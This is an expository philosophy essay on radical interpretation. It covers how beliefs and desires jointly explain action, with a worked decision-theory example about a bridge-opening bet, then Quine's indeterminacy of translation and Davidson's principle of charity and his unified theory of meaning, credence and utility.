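# Radical Interpretation, the Intentional Stance and the Indeterminacy of Belief and Desire

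## How beliefs and desires combine to explain action

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person believes, wants and means with no prior knowledge of any of these. Philosophers use it as a thought experiment to ask what makes it true that someone has a particular belief or desire. W. V. O. Quine started the discussion in 1960 by imagining a translator among speakers of an unknown language, and Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each adapted the idea. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a state of affairs. A person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or fear that it will. People ascribe such states to one another on the evidence of what others do and say. The difficulty behind the whole debate is that an action comes from a belief and a desire together, so a different belief, combined with a suitably different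 desire, can account for the same action.

### One refusal, two explanations

Someone offers a woman a ticket for 40 that pays 100 if a new bridge opens on Monday and nothing if it does not. She refuses. This could be because she doubts that the bridge will open, or because she thinks it may well open but dislikes gambling.

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, shows how the two trade off. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person believes something, and a utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the person's credence that the act will lead to it, and add up the results:

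EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Suppose for simplicity that each unit of money matters equally to the woman, and let p be her credence that the bridge opens. The ticket leaves her 60 better off if the bridge opens and 40 worse off if it does not, so buying has an expected utility of 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40. Refusing has an expected utility of 0. If she maximises expected utility, she refuses when p is below 0.4, because buying then has the lower expected utility.

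If she also dislikes gambling, with a distaste of strength g in the same units as the money, then buying is worth 100p − 40 − g to her, and she refuses whenever 100p − g is less than 40. From her refusal we get one inequality with two unknowns, so it fits both a credence of 0.3 with no distaste and a credence of 0.55 with a distaste of 25. Haggling would not distinguish the two cases, since in each she would pay up to 30 for the ticket and no more. She could also refuse without any distaste for gambling itself. If losing 40 would hurt her more than winning 60 would please her, she will refuse even at a credence of one half.

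An interpreter could assume either a person's credences or her utilities and infer the other from her choices. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) considers a natural assumption of each kind. If her credences match the objective frequencies, the interpreter can infer her utilities from her choices among gambles. If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, the interpreter can infer her credences. Davidson thinks neither assumption is justified in advance of evidence. Frank Ramsey found a method that uses choices alone. The interpreter looks for an event where the person does not care which outcome brings a prize and which a penalty. In Davidson's example, she is indifferent between getting $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it stays dry, and getting the kick if it rains and the $1,000 if it stays dry. Her credence in rain must then be one half, and the interpreter can use this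 to scale her utilities and then her other credences. The method works only if her choices as a whole form a consistent pattern, and even then it does not fix the numbers uniquely.

### The Humean model

The idea that an act needs both a belief and a desire goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". On Hume's view, the woman can learn by reasoning that the builders are behind schedule, but this won't make her keep her money unless she also cares about keeping it. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu observes that many different theories of motivation descend from Hume's remark. His own version makes two claims. The first is that action requires a desire, and requires no mental states other than a desire and a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change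 a person's desires only if it starts from a desire.

Davidson gave the model its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He argues that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason. "Pro attitude" is much broader than "desire" in ordinary speech, since it includes urges, moral views, social conventions, economic prejudices and private goals. So the woman who refuses the ticket out of religious scruple has, in this technical sense, a desire that explains her refusal. A pro attitude does not require approval, since a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing that it would be worth doing.

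A primary reason explains an act only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. An interpreter therefore also has to work out which descriptions of an act the agent had in mind. By refusing the ticket, the woman may also have snubbed the man who was selling it. If she knew that and wanted to snub him, there is a third explanation of her refusal, unrelated to bridges or gambling.

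Davidson's more contested thesis was that the primary reason causes the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson*, the orthodoxy of the time, which drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an act by placing it in a larger pattern of rational behaviour, not by identifying its cause. Davidson agreed that a reason places an act in such a pattern and shows what the agent saw in its favour. But a person can have a reason for an act and perform it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose the woman doubts the bridge and dislikes gambling. Either attitude would make sense of her refusal. If she refused only because of the doubt, then on Davidson's account the doubt caused her refusal and the dislike did not. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later survey of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for making the causal view dominant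 again, so much so that many now take it for an obvious truth.

An interpreter cannot identify a person's reason for acting just by finding the belief and desire that caused the act. Davidson imagines an Oedipus who is hurrying along the road to kill his father and kills a surly old man who is in his way, so that he can get on with the job. The old man is his father. His desire to kill his father caused him to kill his father, but that was not his reason for killing the old man. The belief and desire must cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right way is without using notions such as evidence and good reasons. So to pick out the right cause, an interpreter already needs a view of what it would be reasonable for the person to do.

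All this assumes that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, explains the difference by direction of fit. A belief is meant to fit the world, so a mismatch is a fault in the belief, whereas a mismatch between a desire and the world calls for a change in the world. Smith turns this metaphor into a claim about how the states behave. Someone who believes that a bridge is open tends to lose that belief when she sees that it is closed. If she wants it to be open, she tends to keep the desire, which disposes her to do something about it, such as writing to the council. Smith's argument for the Humean view is that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, which is being in a state that the world must fit. Only desires are such states, so every motivating reason includes a desire.

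Anti-Humeans reply that some beliefs motivate by themselves. A man who finds a purse and judges that he ought to return it seems to need no further desire to act, and some philosophers conclude that his judgement is a "besire", a single state with both directions of fit. Smith answers that no state could have both, because the same observation would have to both eliminate it and leave it in place. Lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare object that the two directions of fit attach to different contents. Someone who judges that racism is wrong believes that it is wrong and wants there to be less of it. The combination is therefore coherent, and Smith can say only that besires explain nothing that beliefs and desires do not already explain. That criticism seems fair, and it reduces the dispute to which account is simpler. Even if the anti-Humeans were right, this would not help the interpreter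 of the ticket refusal, because she would have one more candidate to consider, a bare belief that gambling is wrong.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

An interpretation fits a person's behaviour when the beliefs and desires it ascribes would make that behaviour sensible. Lewis made this a formal requirement. In Piper's summary in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, whenever Lewis's subject, Karl, raises an arm, the interpreter must credit him with beliefs and desires that make raising it then worthwhile. Several interpretations often meet this standard. "We cannot tell which is right" can mean three different things, and people who accept one often believe they have established another.

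In the mildest case, the available evidence fits several interpretations. This is ordinary underdetermination, and more evidence may resolve it. The two women who would each pay up to 30 for the ticket would pay different amounts for the opposite ticket, which pays 100 if the bridge does not open. The doubter thinks the bridge is 70 per cent likely not to open and will pay up to 70. The woman who dislikes gambling thinks this 45 per cent likely, subtracts 25 for her distaste, and will pay no more than 20.

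A much stronger claim is that several interpretations would fit all of a person's possible behaviour, so that they agree about everything the person would do or say in any circumstances. We can illustrate the claim by trying to reconcile the credence of 0.55 with the new evidence. Suppose the woman's family runs the ferry that the bridge will replace, so betting on the bridge feels disloyal to her and betting against it feels like solidarity. If the first feeling lowers the price she would pay for a ticket by a quarter of its payout, and the second raises it by the same amount, her prices exactly match the doubter's.

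| Interpretation | Credence that the bridge opens | Feeling about the bet | Most she would pay for a ticket on opening | Most she would pay for a ticket on not opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.30 | none | 30 | 70 |
| Dislikes gambling | 0.55 | −25 for any bet | 30 | 20 |
| Loyal to the ferry | 0.55 | −25 for a bet on opening, +25 for a bet against | 30 | 70 |

Further tests would also separate the doubter from the ferry loyalist. If engineers certify the bridge and both women become almost certain that it will open, the doubter's price for the first ticket rises to nearly 100 and the loyalist's only to about 75. An interpreter who wants to keep the losing hypothesis must then add an assumption, perhaps that the doubter came to dislike bridges at the same moment. Each added assumption brings in further attitudes because, as Davidson insists, a belief makes sense only as it coheres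 with the person's other beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears. Examples can't prove whether some rival hypothesis can always be saved by adding enough assumptions. Either answer needs a general argument.

Indeterminacy is the claim that when rival interpretations fit all the evidence, no fact makes one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's scepticism about meaning as constitutive rather than epistemological, because he thought there were no definite meanings to discover, not that they were hard to discover. Even underdetermination by all possible behaviour does not establish indeterminacy. Two theories of the early universe might fit every observation anyone could ever make, and one of them might still be true. Indeterminacy follows only with the further premise that nothing except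 behaviour could make an interpretation correct. Someone who thinks beliefs are brain states will reject that premise, and can accept that two interpretations fit all behaviour equally well while holding that one of them is correct.

If there is indeterminacy, it may or may not matter. It is benign when one interpreter doubles all the utilities that another assigns, because they disagree about nothing, just as a cook who weighs in grams does not disagree with one who weighs in ounces. Whether the woman is a doubter or a ferry loyalist matters more, for example to a friend who wants to do right by her. If she is a doubter, her low credence may be a mistake, and the friend can help by showing her the engineers' report. If she is loyal to the ferry, she needs no correcting, and the friend should perhaps leave her alone. If no fact settled which of the two she is, no fact about her beliefs and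 desires would settle how to treat her well.

Quine argued that rival translation schemes can fit all the behavioural evidence and that none is uniquely right, since there are no further facts about meaning. Davidson accepted that there may be "no objective grounds for choice" between the best theories of a person, but held that if interpreters find others largely right and rational, the theories will differ only as measurements in grams and ounces do. Lewis thought that further constraints, such as a preference for ascribing thoughts about natural properties like green over gerrymandered ones, leave no serious indeterminacy. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns that make behaviour predictable, and two interpretations that pick out different patterns in the same behaviour can both be correct. Realist critics of these views say that facts other than behaviour, such as the structure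 and causes of the states in a person's head, make one interpretation true, whether or not anyone could find out which.

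## Quine: no fact decides between rival translations

The interpreter of the ticket refusal shared a language with the woman and could ask her why she refused. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) removes that advantage by imagining a linguist among a people whose language no outsider has learned, with no interpreter and no related language to help. The linguist has to write a manual that pairs every sentence of that language with an English one, a task Quine calls radical translation. The linguist can observe what reaches the speakers' senses and how they respond, and in Quine's view there are no other facts for a translation to get right.

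### From "Gavagai" to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a provisional translation. Waiting for more remarks is a poor way to test it, because someone who volunteers "Rabbit" when he sees a rabbit does not also volunteer "Animal", though he would agree to both. The linguist therefore has to present sentences to the speaker in varied circumstances and note whether he assents or dissents.

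This requires telling "yes" from "no" in a language whose speakers may not nod to mean "yes". Suppose the usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's remarks back to him and see which word he gives, since people mostly agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves him calmer. Both tests yield only a working guess, which the linguist may drop if all the translation work based on it goes badly.

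Quine defines a substitute for meaning that rests on behaviour alone. A stimulation s, such as a glimpse of a rabbit, belongs to a sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning for a speaker if there is another stimulation s′ such that he would dissent from the sentence if asked after s′, and then assent if asked again after s. The change of verdict shows that s prompted the assent, whereas a speaker who knew that a friend was out tracking a giraffe would assent to "He is tracking a giraffe" all day, whatever he saw. The negative stimulus meaning is defined in the same way with assent and dissent exchanged, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. The definition mentions stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake would prompt the same assent.

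Assent is an act, so it depends on what the speaker believes and wants. A hunter may dissent from "Gavagai?" with the rabbit's ears in plain sight, because he thinks the linguist is asking whether there is anything to shoot. Another speaker may assent to a mere rustle in the grass because he saw rabbits there an hour ago. The linguist can filter out these quirks by asking other people at other times. But suppose everyone in the region knows of a fly that hovers near rabbits, and assents on seeing the fly beside a blurred shape. We could say that "Gavagai" means rabbit and that they also have a belief about flies, or that the fly has become part of what the word means. Quine thinks no experiment could decide between these descriptions, and neither could a full history of how the people learned about the fly.

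Quine calls a sentence observational to the extent that its stimulus meaning is the same for all speakers. "Red" does very well and "Rabbit" nearly as well. "Bachelor" does badly, because speakers assent to it when they see the face of someone they know to be a bachelor, and different speakers know different people. The linguist can therefore translate observation sentences directly. The linguist can also find words that work like "not" and "and", by their effects on assent and dissent, and can recognise sentences that people accept whatever happens. Even without knowing what two sentences mean, the linguist can discover that a speaker always gives both the same verdict.

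The rest of the manual depends on what Quine calls analytical hypotheses. The linguist cuts the utterances into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and equates them with English words and constructions. The hypotheses must agree with the translations already made, and they yield an English sentence for each of the unlimited number of native ones. If "All rabbits are men reincarnate" comes out as the translation of a sentence the whole community firmly accepts, the linguist should suspect that the hypotheses are wrong before suspecting that the community is. Davidson later made this rule of thumb into a principle. Most of the resulting translations rest on the hypotheses alone. Nothing the natives might do could count against these translations, so the lack of counterevidence does not support them.

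### The argument from below

"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match as whole sentences. It does not follow that the terms "gavagai" and "rabbit" apply to the same things. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of a rabbit's life, and an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its head. Pointing is no help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the question uses a native expression for "the same", and that expression needs translating too. Quine observes that a change in its translation can cancel a change in the translation of "gavagai":

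| In the native language | Rabbit manual | Stage manual |
|---|---|---|
| The term "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| The expression for comparing two things | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| The linguist's question, pointing at dawn and again at dusk | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that one? |
| The answer, if one rabbit was there both times | yes | yes |

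Quine expects that similar changes to plurals, pronouns and other grammatical devices could keep every sentence in line with the circumstances in which people assent to it. If so, nothing people say or would say settles which objects their terms apply to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference. He produced no complete rival manual because, he said, it would take as much work as the original. His argument therefore depends on whether the changes can be carried out across the whole language.

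Gareth Evans challenged Quine's claim in "Identity and Predication" (1975) by testing the alternative translations of "gavagai" in longer phrases. Suppose "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, and consider the native phrase for "white rabbit". If the word for "white" applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot wrongly makes the phrase true, because its foot is a white rabbit part. If the word applies only to parts of white rabbits, this problem disappears, but the phrase for "white house" no longer applies to white houses. If it applies to parts of any white thing, the brown rabbit makes the phrase true again, since its toes are parts of a white foot. Evans also argued that tense raises a problem for the translation on which "gavagai" applies to rabbit stages. He conceded that some cleverer proposal might still vindicate Quine.

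Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, tries to supply a workable rival translation by writing out exact rules of interpretation for a fragment of English. In his version of the part reading, "white" applies to a part if that part, together with the other parts of the same thing, has a white surface. The topic of conversation decides whether the "thing" is a rabbit, a foot or a house. This removes Evans's difficulty with "white rabbit". The stage reading can also be defended. A present stage counts as having run if an earlier stage of the same animal was running. If we count stages of one animal as one, there is one rabbit in the hutch, not endlessly many.

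But Williams does not save the part reading from an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Any bit of a rabbit's ear is part of both a rabbit and an ear, so if "rabbit" and "ear" apply to parts, "something is both a rabbit and an ear" should be true. No speaker of English would assent to that sentence. Williams considers whether the topic could shift in the middle of the sentence, but leaves the objection as a serious problem. The corresponding consequence of the stage reading is that one thing can be both a statue and a lump of clay, which sounds quite acceptable. So, at least for the fragment of English that Williams covers, Evans's method defeats or nearly defeats the part reading, but does not defeat the stage reading, the other of Quine's two best-known alternatives.

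Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complains that readers had taken the rabbit example for the foundation of his doctrine. He says that "Gavagai" has only one translation as a sentence, because exactly the same stimulations prompt "Rabbit" and "Rabbit stage", which makes them interchangeable. The example shows at most that terms are inscrutable. He thinks Japanese provides a real case of this. To count five oxen, a Japanese speaker uses a numeral, a classifier for animals and a noun. A translator can attach the classifier to the numeral and take the noun to apply to individual oxen, or attach it to the noun and take the noun to mean cattle in bulk, as in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means five oxen either way. This kind of indeterminacy looks harmless, since a hunter will aim at the same place whether the guide's word is translated as "rabbit" or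 "rabbit stage".

For a stronger conclusion, reassigning the terms would have to change the truth value of whole sentences. Quine takes up an example of this from Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can identify the whole numbers with sets in different ways. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, so that 5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ernst Zermelo identified each number with the set whose only member is the number before it, so that 5 = {4}. Ordinary arithmetic is the same either way, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's identification and false on Zermelo's. However, as Harman and Quine both recognise, nobody has any use for this sentence until they have chosen one of the identifications.

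### The argument from above

Quine's main argument in 1970 starts from physics. He holds that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still both fit every truth that an observation sentence could state about any place and time, whether or not anyone was there to look. A linguist translating a foreign physicist matches the physicist's observation sentences with English ones by their stimulus meanings, but needs analytical hypotheses to translate the theoretical sentences. Only the match between observation sentences ultimately justifies those hypotheses. So if observations leave the choice between A and B open, the match also leaves open whether the physicist believes A or B.

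Quine doesn't say what A and B are, but Newton's mechanics offers an illustration. Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a constant ten kilometres a second. Let A be the theory that it is at rest and B the theory that it is drifting. One manual translates one of the physicist's sentences as "The universe is at rest". Another translates it as "The universe is drifting", and adds the drift to every velocity he mentions elsewhere. A linguist who accepts A will count the sentence as true on the first manual and false on the second. New experiments won't help, because A and B predict the same results. Questioning the physicist won't help either, because the linguist must use the physicist's language, and each manual has its own translation of both the question and the reply.

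The linguist would prefer the manual without the extra drift, and Quine agrees that simplicity can guide such choices. If both A and B require very clumsy translations, the linguist may credit the physicist with some third theory, or with no coherent theory at all. Quine's argument concerns the remaining possibility, in which A and B work about equally well. The linguist would then adopt whichever manual came to mind first, and Quine doubts that it makes sense to ask which theory the physicist really believes. This extends the thesis from meaning to belief, since the two manuals credit the same man with different beliefs. Quine describes this possibility but gives no worked-out example.

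### Chomsky's objection and Quine's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1968) that the indeterminacy of translation is ordinary underdetermination. A claim about what a speaker means goes beyond his assents and dissents, just as a claim about electrons goes beyond meter readings, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, makes the same objection and adds that indeterminacy is even less credible for minds than for physics, because people also have a first-person view of their own minds.

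Quine answers, without naming Chomsky, that the indeterminacy of translation is "additional" to that of physics. Suppose we settle on A by whatever methods physicists use, and so take B to be false. We can still translate the foreigner as believing A or as believing B. The two theories describe different physical worlds, but both translation manuals describe one man with the same nerves and the same dispositions to speak. This reply rests on Quine's physicalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the example of temperature. There are facts about temperature because the average kinetic energy of the molecules fixes it. Quine thinks there are facts about a subject only if the physical facts settle it in this way, and that they do not settle translation. That is why he had written in 1960 that where analytical hypotheses conflict there is not even "an objective matter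 to be right or wrong about".

The reply shows that Quine's claim differs from the one Chomsky attacks, so the comparison with electrons does not refute it. Whether the claim is true depends on whether all the physical facts, including those about the brain, leave the choice of manual open. Quine's arguments are mostly about behaviour, and he says less about the brain. He grants that a bilingual's nerves may encode a pairing of sentences, but replies that another bilingual could have a different pairing and still speak each language in exactly the same way. In 1970 he adds that we should not expect a separate mechanism for every distinction that ordinary talk about minds can express. That seems right as a general warning, but it does not show that the distinction between believing A and believing B lacks a mechanism. Quine therefore gives little reason to doubt that the brain or its causal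 history could favour one manual.

Quine addresses his argument only to people who already accept that incompatible physical theories can fit all possible observations, and he says that its conclusion extends only as far as they accept this. Someone who accepts it only for the most speculative physics need accept indeterminacy only in translating speculative physics. Quine himself thinks that this is also true of ordinary talk about ordinary bodies. His thesis needs this stronger assumption to apply to everyday beliefs, such as the belief that a bridge will open on Monday.

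One could also object that two translation manuals that fit all of a person's speech are equivalent as wholes, and only seem to conflict when we compare single sentences out of context. Quine calls this account fair enough, apart from its loose use of "meaning". If it is right, much of the indeterminacy may be harmless. But Quine adds that the doctrine of indeterminacy still needs stating, because we translate bit by bit and take each sentence to have its own meaning. We also ascribe beliefs one at a time.

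The same argument applies to people who speak our own language. Quine says that with enough ingenuity we could credit a neighbour who speaks English with views that nobody has imagined, and still fit everything she would say in any circumstances. We don't, because it is so easy to take her words to mean what ours do. The woman who refused the ticket may explain that she doubts the bridge will open. This supports the first explanation of her refusal only if she means by "doubt" what her interpreter means by it, and the interpreter's evidence for that is again what the woman says and does.

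## Davidson: charity makes interpretation possible

Someone could have a translation manual like the one Quine's linguist writes and understand neither of its languages. Davidson therefore asks what an interpreter would need to know to understand a speaker, and what evidence could support that knowledge. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, points out that Quine records only outward assent and dissent, whereas Davidson assumes that an interpreter can detect the attitude behind them, which he calls holding a sentence true. An interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means.

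### Two unknowns in every remark

Kurt looks out of the window and says "Es regnet". The interpreter can see that he is sincere, so she knows he holds the sentence true. He holds it true partly because of what the words mean in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. She could work out the meaning if she knew the belief, or the belief if she knew the meaning, but she knows neither. The words might mean that it is raining, and Kurt has noticed the rain. Or they might mean that it is snowing, and Kurt, who is short-sighted, has mistaken the rain for snow.

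Davidson calls holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) he compares separating the two to separating credences from utilities, the problem the ticket refusal raised. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's solution to Ramsey, who held one factor fixed to solve for the other. Davidson holds belief fixed by having his interpreter start from the assumption that Kurt shares her beliefs about the weather, so that she only has to find out what his words mean.

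### From "Es regnet" to a theory of truth

"Radical Interpretation" (1973) sets out the reasoning for this one sentence. The interpreter observes that Kurt, who belongs to the German speech community, holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and that it is raining near him on Saturday at noon. After many such observations she generalises: German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near them at that time. She takes this as support for a claim about truth:

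"Es regnet" is true in German, when spoken by x at time t, if and only if it is raining near x at t.

In the last step, the interpreter moves from what speakers hold true to what is true. She can do this only if the speakers are mostly right about the rain. They will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a neighbour's sprinkler hits the window, so Davidson looks for the theory that fits best and does not expect a generalisation without exceptions.

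The claim about "Es regnet" is a T-sentence, which states the conditions under which a sentence is true. The logician Alfred Tarski had used T-sentences to define truth for formal languages, and he assumed that we know which sentences translate which. Davidson instead takes truth as already understood and uses it to explain meaning. An interpreter needs a T-sentence for each of the unlimited number of sentences that Kurt could utter. Davidson's *Truth and Meaning* (1967) begins with the widely accepted demand that a theory of meaning show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. A theory of truth can meet this demand with a finite list of rules. One rule might be that "Schnee" refers to snow and another that "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together they yield the T-sentence that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

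But "if and only if" requires only that both sides be true or both be false. Since snow is white and grass is green, "Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, and knowing that would not help anyone understand German. Davidson's answer relies on holism, the view that beliefs, desires and meanings can be ascribed only together, as parts of a whole pattern. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an interpreter who reached this odd T-sentence by taking "Schnee" to refer to grass would have trouble explaining why Germans point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee". T-sentences must also hold as laws, in imagined circumstances as well as actual ones. If all snow turned black and grass stayed green, "Schnee ist weiss" would become false, and so would the odd T-sentence.

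### The two parts of charity

The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should find the other person largely right and rational by the interpreter's own standards. Neil Wilson introduced the term in 1959 for a narrower rule for deciding whom a name refers to. Suppose a man called Charles says, among other things, that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boudica, the British queen. If "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, the first two claims are true. If it refers to Boudica's husband Prasutagus, only the last is. Wilson picks the person who makes the largest number of Charles's claims true. Quine took over the term for his rule of thumb about implausible translations, but he did not think a linguist must always follow it. Rabinowicz quotes a late text in which Quine allows departures that offer "striking simplifications".

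Davidson's version of the principle has two parts. Under coherence, the interpreter ascribes beliefs that mostly fit together logically. Under correspondence, she takes the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings to be mostly true. In the 1973 procedure she applies coherence first, looking for words that behave like "not", "and" and "all" so that she can find logical structure in Kurt's sentences. She then turns to sentences such as "Es regnet", which Kurt holds true at some times and not at others as his surroundings change. She turns last to sentences that people dispute or accept whatever happens, and by then she has already interpreted many of the words in them.

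The second part requires the interpreter to know which feature of the surroundings a belief concerns. Quine had tied observation sentences to patterns of stimulation at the senses, whereas Davidson ties them to objects and events that speaker and interpreter can both observe. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, defends this choice with an example of two people who each hide behind a tree when a lion appears. Each person's belief that a lion is there has many causes, including the lion, the light reaching the eye and the firing of the optic nerve. Each person sees the lion and also sees the other hide. They do not share any light or nerves, so the lion is the nearest cause that their reactions have in common. Davidson concludes that their beliefs are about the lion. He calls this arrangement triangulation and says that it also allows for mistakes. If one of them sees the lion in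 poor light and reacts as he normally does to a gazelle, their reactions differ.

### Why Davidson thinks charity is not optional

Davidson regards charity as a condition of interpretation, not as generosity. An interpreter who dropped it would have no way to ascribe any beliefs to Kurt, even foolish ones. Davidson argues for this from holism. A belief is about rain, and not about snow or smoke, because of its links with other beliefs, such as that rain is wet and falls from clouds. His example in "Thought and Talk" (1975) is the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and Davidson wonders whether someone who believed none of that was thinking about the earth at all. The more mistakes an interpreter ascribes to someone about a subject, the less reason she has to think they are about that subject.

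Something similar is true of logical consistency. A person may hold two conflicting beliefs, but if Kurt appeared to affirm and deny everything at once, the interpreter would have no ground for saying whether he believed a claim or its denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ascription an interpreter makes using charity may turn out wrong, and she should then revise it. But she cannot give up charity itself and continue to interpret.

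Ellis objects that even if an interpreter has to assume that Kurt is mostly right, Kurt could have beliefs that no interpreter would ever recover. Davidson rules this out because he thinks of beliefs from the start as "constructs" that we use to make sense of what people say and do, but Ellis finds hardly any independent argument for this view. In 1973 Davidson held that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation. This would have explained why an interpreter's methods reveal what beliefs are, but he later abandoned the claim.

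The flat earth example does not have this weakness, because it concerns what makes a thought a thought about the earth, which doesn't require an interpreter. But it supports less than Davidson wants. The ancients walked on the earth, ploughed it and knew a great deal about it, which seems enough for them to have been thinking about it even if their astronomy was entirely wrong. So the example makes it plausible that a person needs some true beliefs about a thing to have false ones, but it does not follow that most of a person's beliefs must be true.

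An interpreter who accepts charity still has to decide where a speaker has gone wrong. Suppose a learner looks at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may be misapplying the concept of a cow, or correctly applying a concept that covers bulls too. Davidson thinks her use of this one sentence can't settle the matter, but her other sentences provide clues. If she accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows and usually not in front of bulls, the interpreter can find out whether she counts a missing udder against calling the animal a cow. He thinks her ability to explain errors is an even better clue, as when people say they thought they saw an oasis.

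### Adding desire

The test with the udder depends on how far a speaker treats one sentence as evidence for another. A list of the sentences she holds true does not include this, since evidence usually raises a person's confidence without making her certain. The interpreter needs her credences, but her choices reveal these only in combination with her utilities. Davidson therefore tries to find meanings, credences and utilities together in several papers, including "A New Basis for Decision Theory" (1985) and "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990).

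Ramsey's method cannot do this without a change, because an interpreter who offers Kurt a prize if it rains must already be able to tell him what the bet is. Davidson begins instead with preferences between sentences. The interpreter can know that Kurt would rather have "Die Sonne scheint" be true than "Es regnet" before she understands either sentence. Davidson adapts this framework from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, replacing Jeffrey's propositions with sentences. Jeffrey assigns a utility to any proposition according to how welcome its truth would be. That utility is the average of the utilities of the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each of them is, given that the proposition is true.

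The interpreter first has to find the logical words. She only needs an expression for "not both", the Sheffer stroke, because all the other connectives that depend only on truth and falsity can be defined from it. "Not p", for example, is "not both p and p". A sentence that is always true, such as "It is raining or it is not", gives nobody any new information, so it provides a neutral point. If Kurt ranks p above the neutral point, he cannot also rank "not p" above it. The interpreter writes p|q for a compound that she suspects means "not both p and q". If she is right, p|p is the negation of p, and q|(q|q) is always true and so neutral. She tests her guess by checking whether p|p never lies on the same side of the neutral point as p.

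Rabinowicz recounts that Davidson needed three attempts to find a workable test. In 1978 he looked for "neither … nor", and in 1979 for the exclusive "either … or". The second attempt assumed that if someone prefers p to q, then "exactly one of p and q" must rank between them. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed Davidson that this is false. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 2 and 3. If p is true in the first two, its average utility is 1, and if q is true in the first and third, its average is 1.5. Exactly one of them is true in the second and third outcomes, which average 2.5, more than either p or q.

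Even the final test is too lenient. Rabinowicz shows that "neither … nor" would pass it, and that even with one more condition to exclude that reading, an expression for "it is impossible that both" might pass. He thinks Davidson could reply, in the spirit of holism, that the interpreter should adopt the best candidate and see whether Kurt's preferences as a whole then form a consistent pattern. He adds that the task would be easy if the interpreter also used evidence about which sentences Kurt holds true. Davidson had relied on this evidence in the 1970s but later did without it, perhaps because a theory based on one kind of evidence was more elegant.

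In the next step the interpreter works out credences and utilities. If the neutral sentence has a utility of 0, then for any sentence p

cr(p) × u(p) + (1 − cr(p)) × u(not p) = 0,

where cr is Kurt's credence and u his utility. Suppose that "Die Sonne scheint" has a utility of 3 for him and its negation a utility of −1. His credence in the sentence must then be one quarter, since a quarter of 3 cancels three quarters of −1. This makes intuitive sense: someone who would be delighted by a piece of news, and barely disappointed by its opposite, must have been expecting the opposite. The utilities themselves come from Kurt's ranking of many compound sentences, with the help of a theorem that, as Rabinowicz objects, requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

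The interpreter relies on charity when she turns to meanings. She now knows how confident Kurt is of each sentence at each time. If his credence in "Es regnet" rises sharply whenever rain begins to fall, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. She can then use links between sentences to help interpret the others. In Davidson's example, if the speaker accepts a sentence that seems to mean that there is a patter on the roof, his credence in the sentence that seems to mean that it is raining should rise. Once the sentences have meanings, the numbers describe beliefs and desires. For example, Kurt thinks that the sun is probably not shining, and wishes that it were. Davidson is not very worried that the interpreter might misidentify the preferences at the start, because he thinks a wrong method of detecting them would lead to nothing intelligible.

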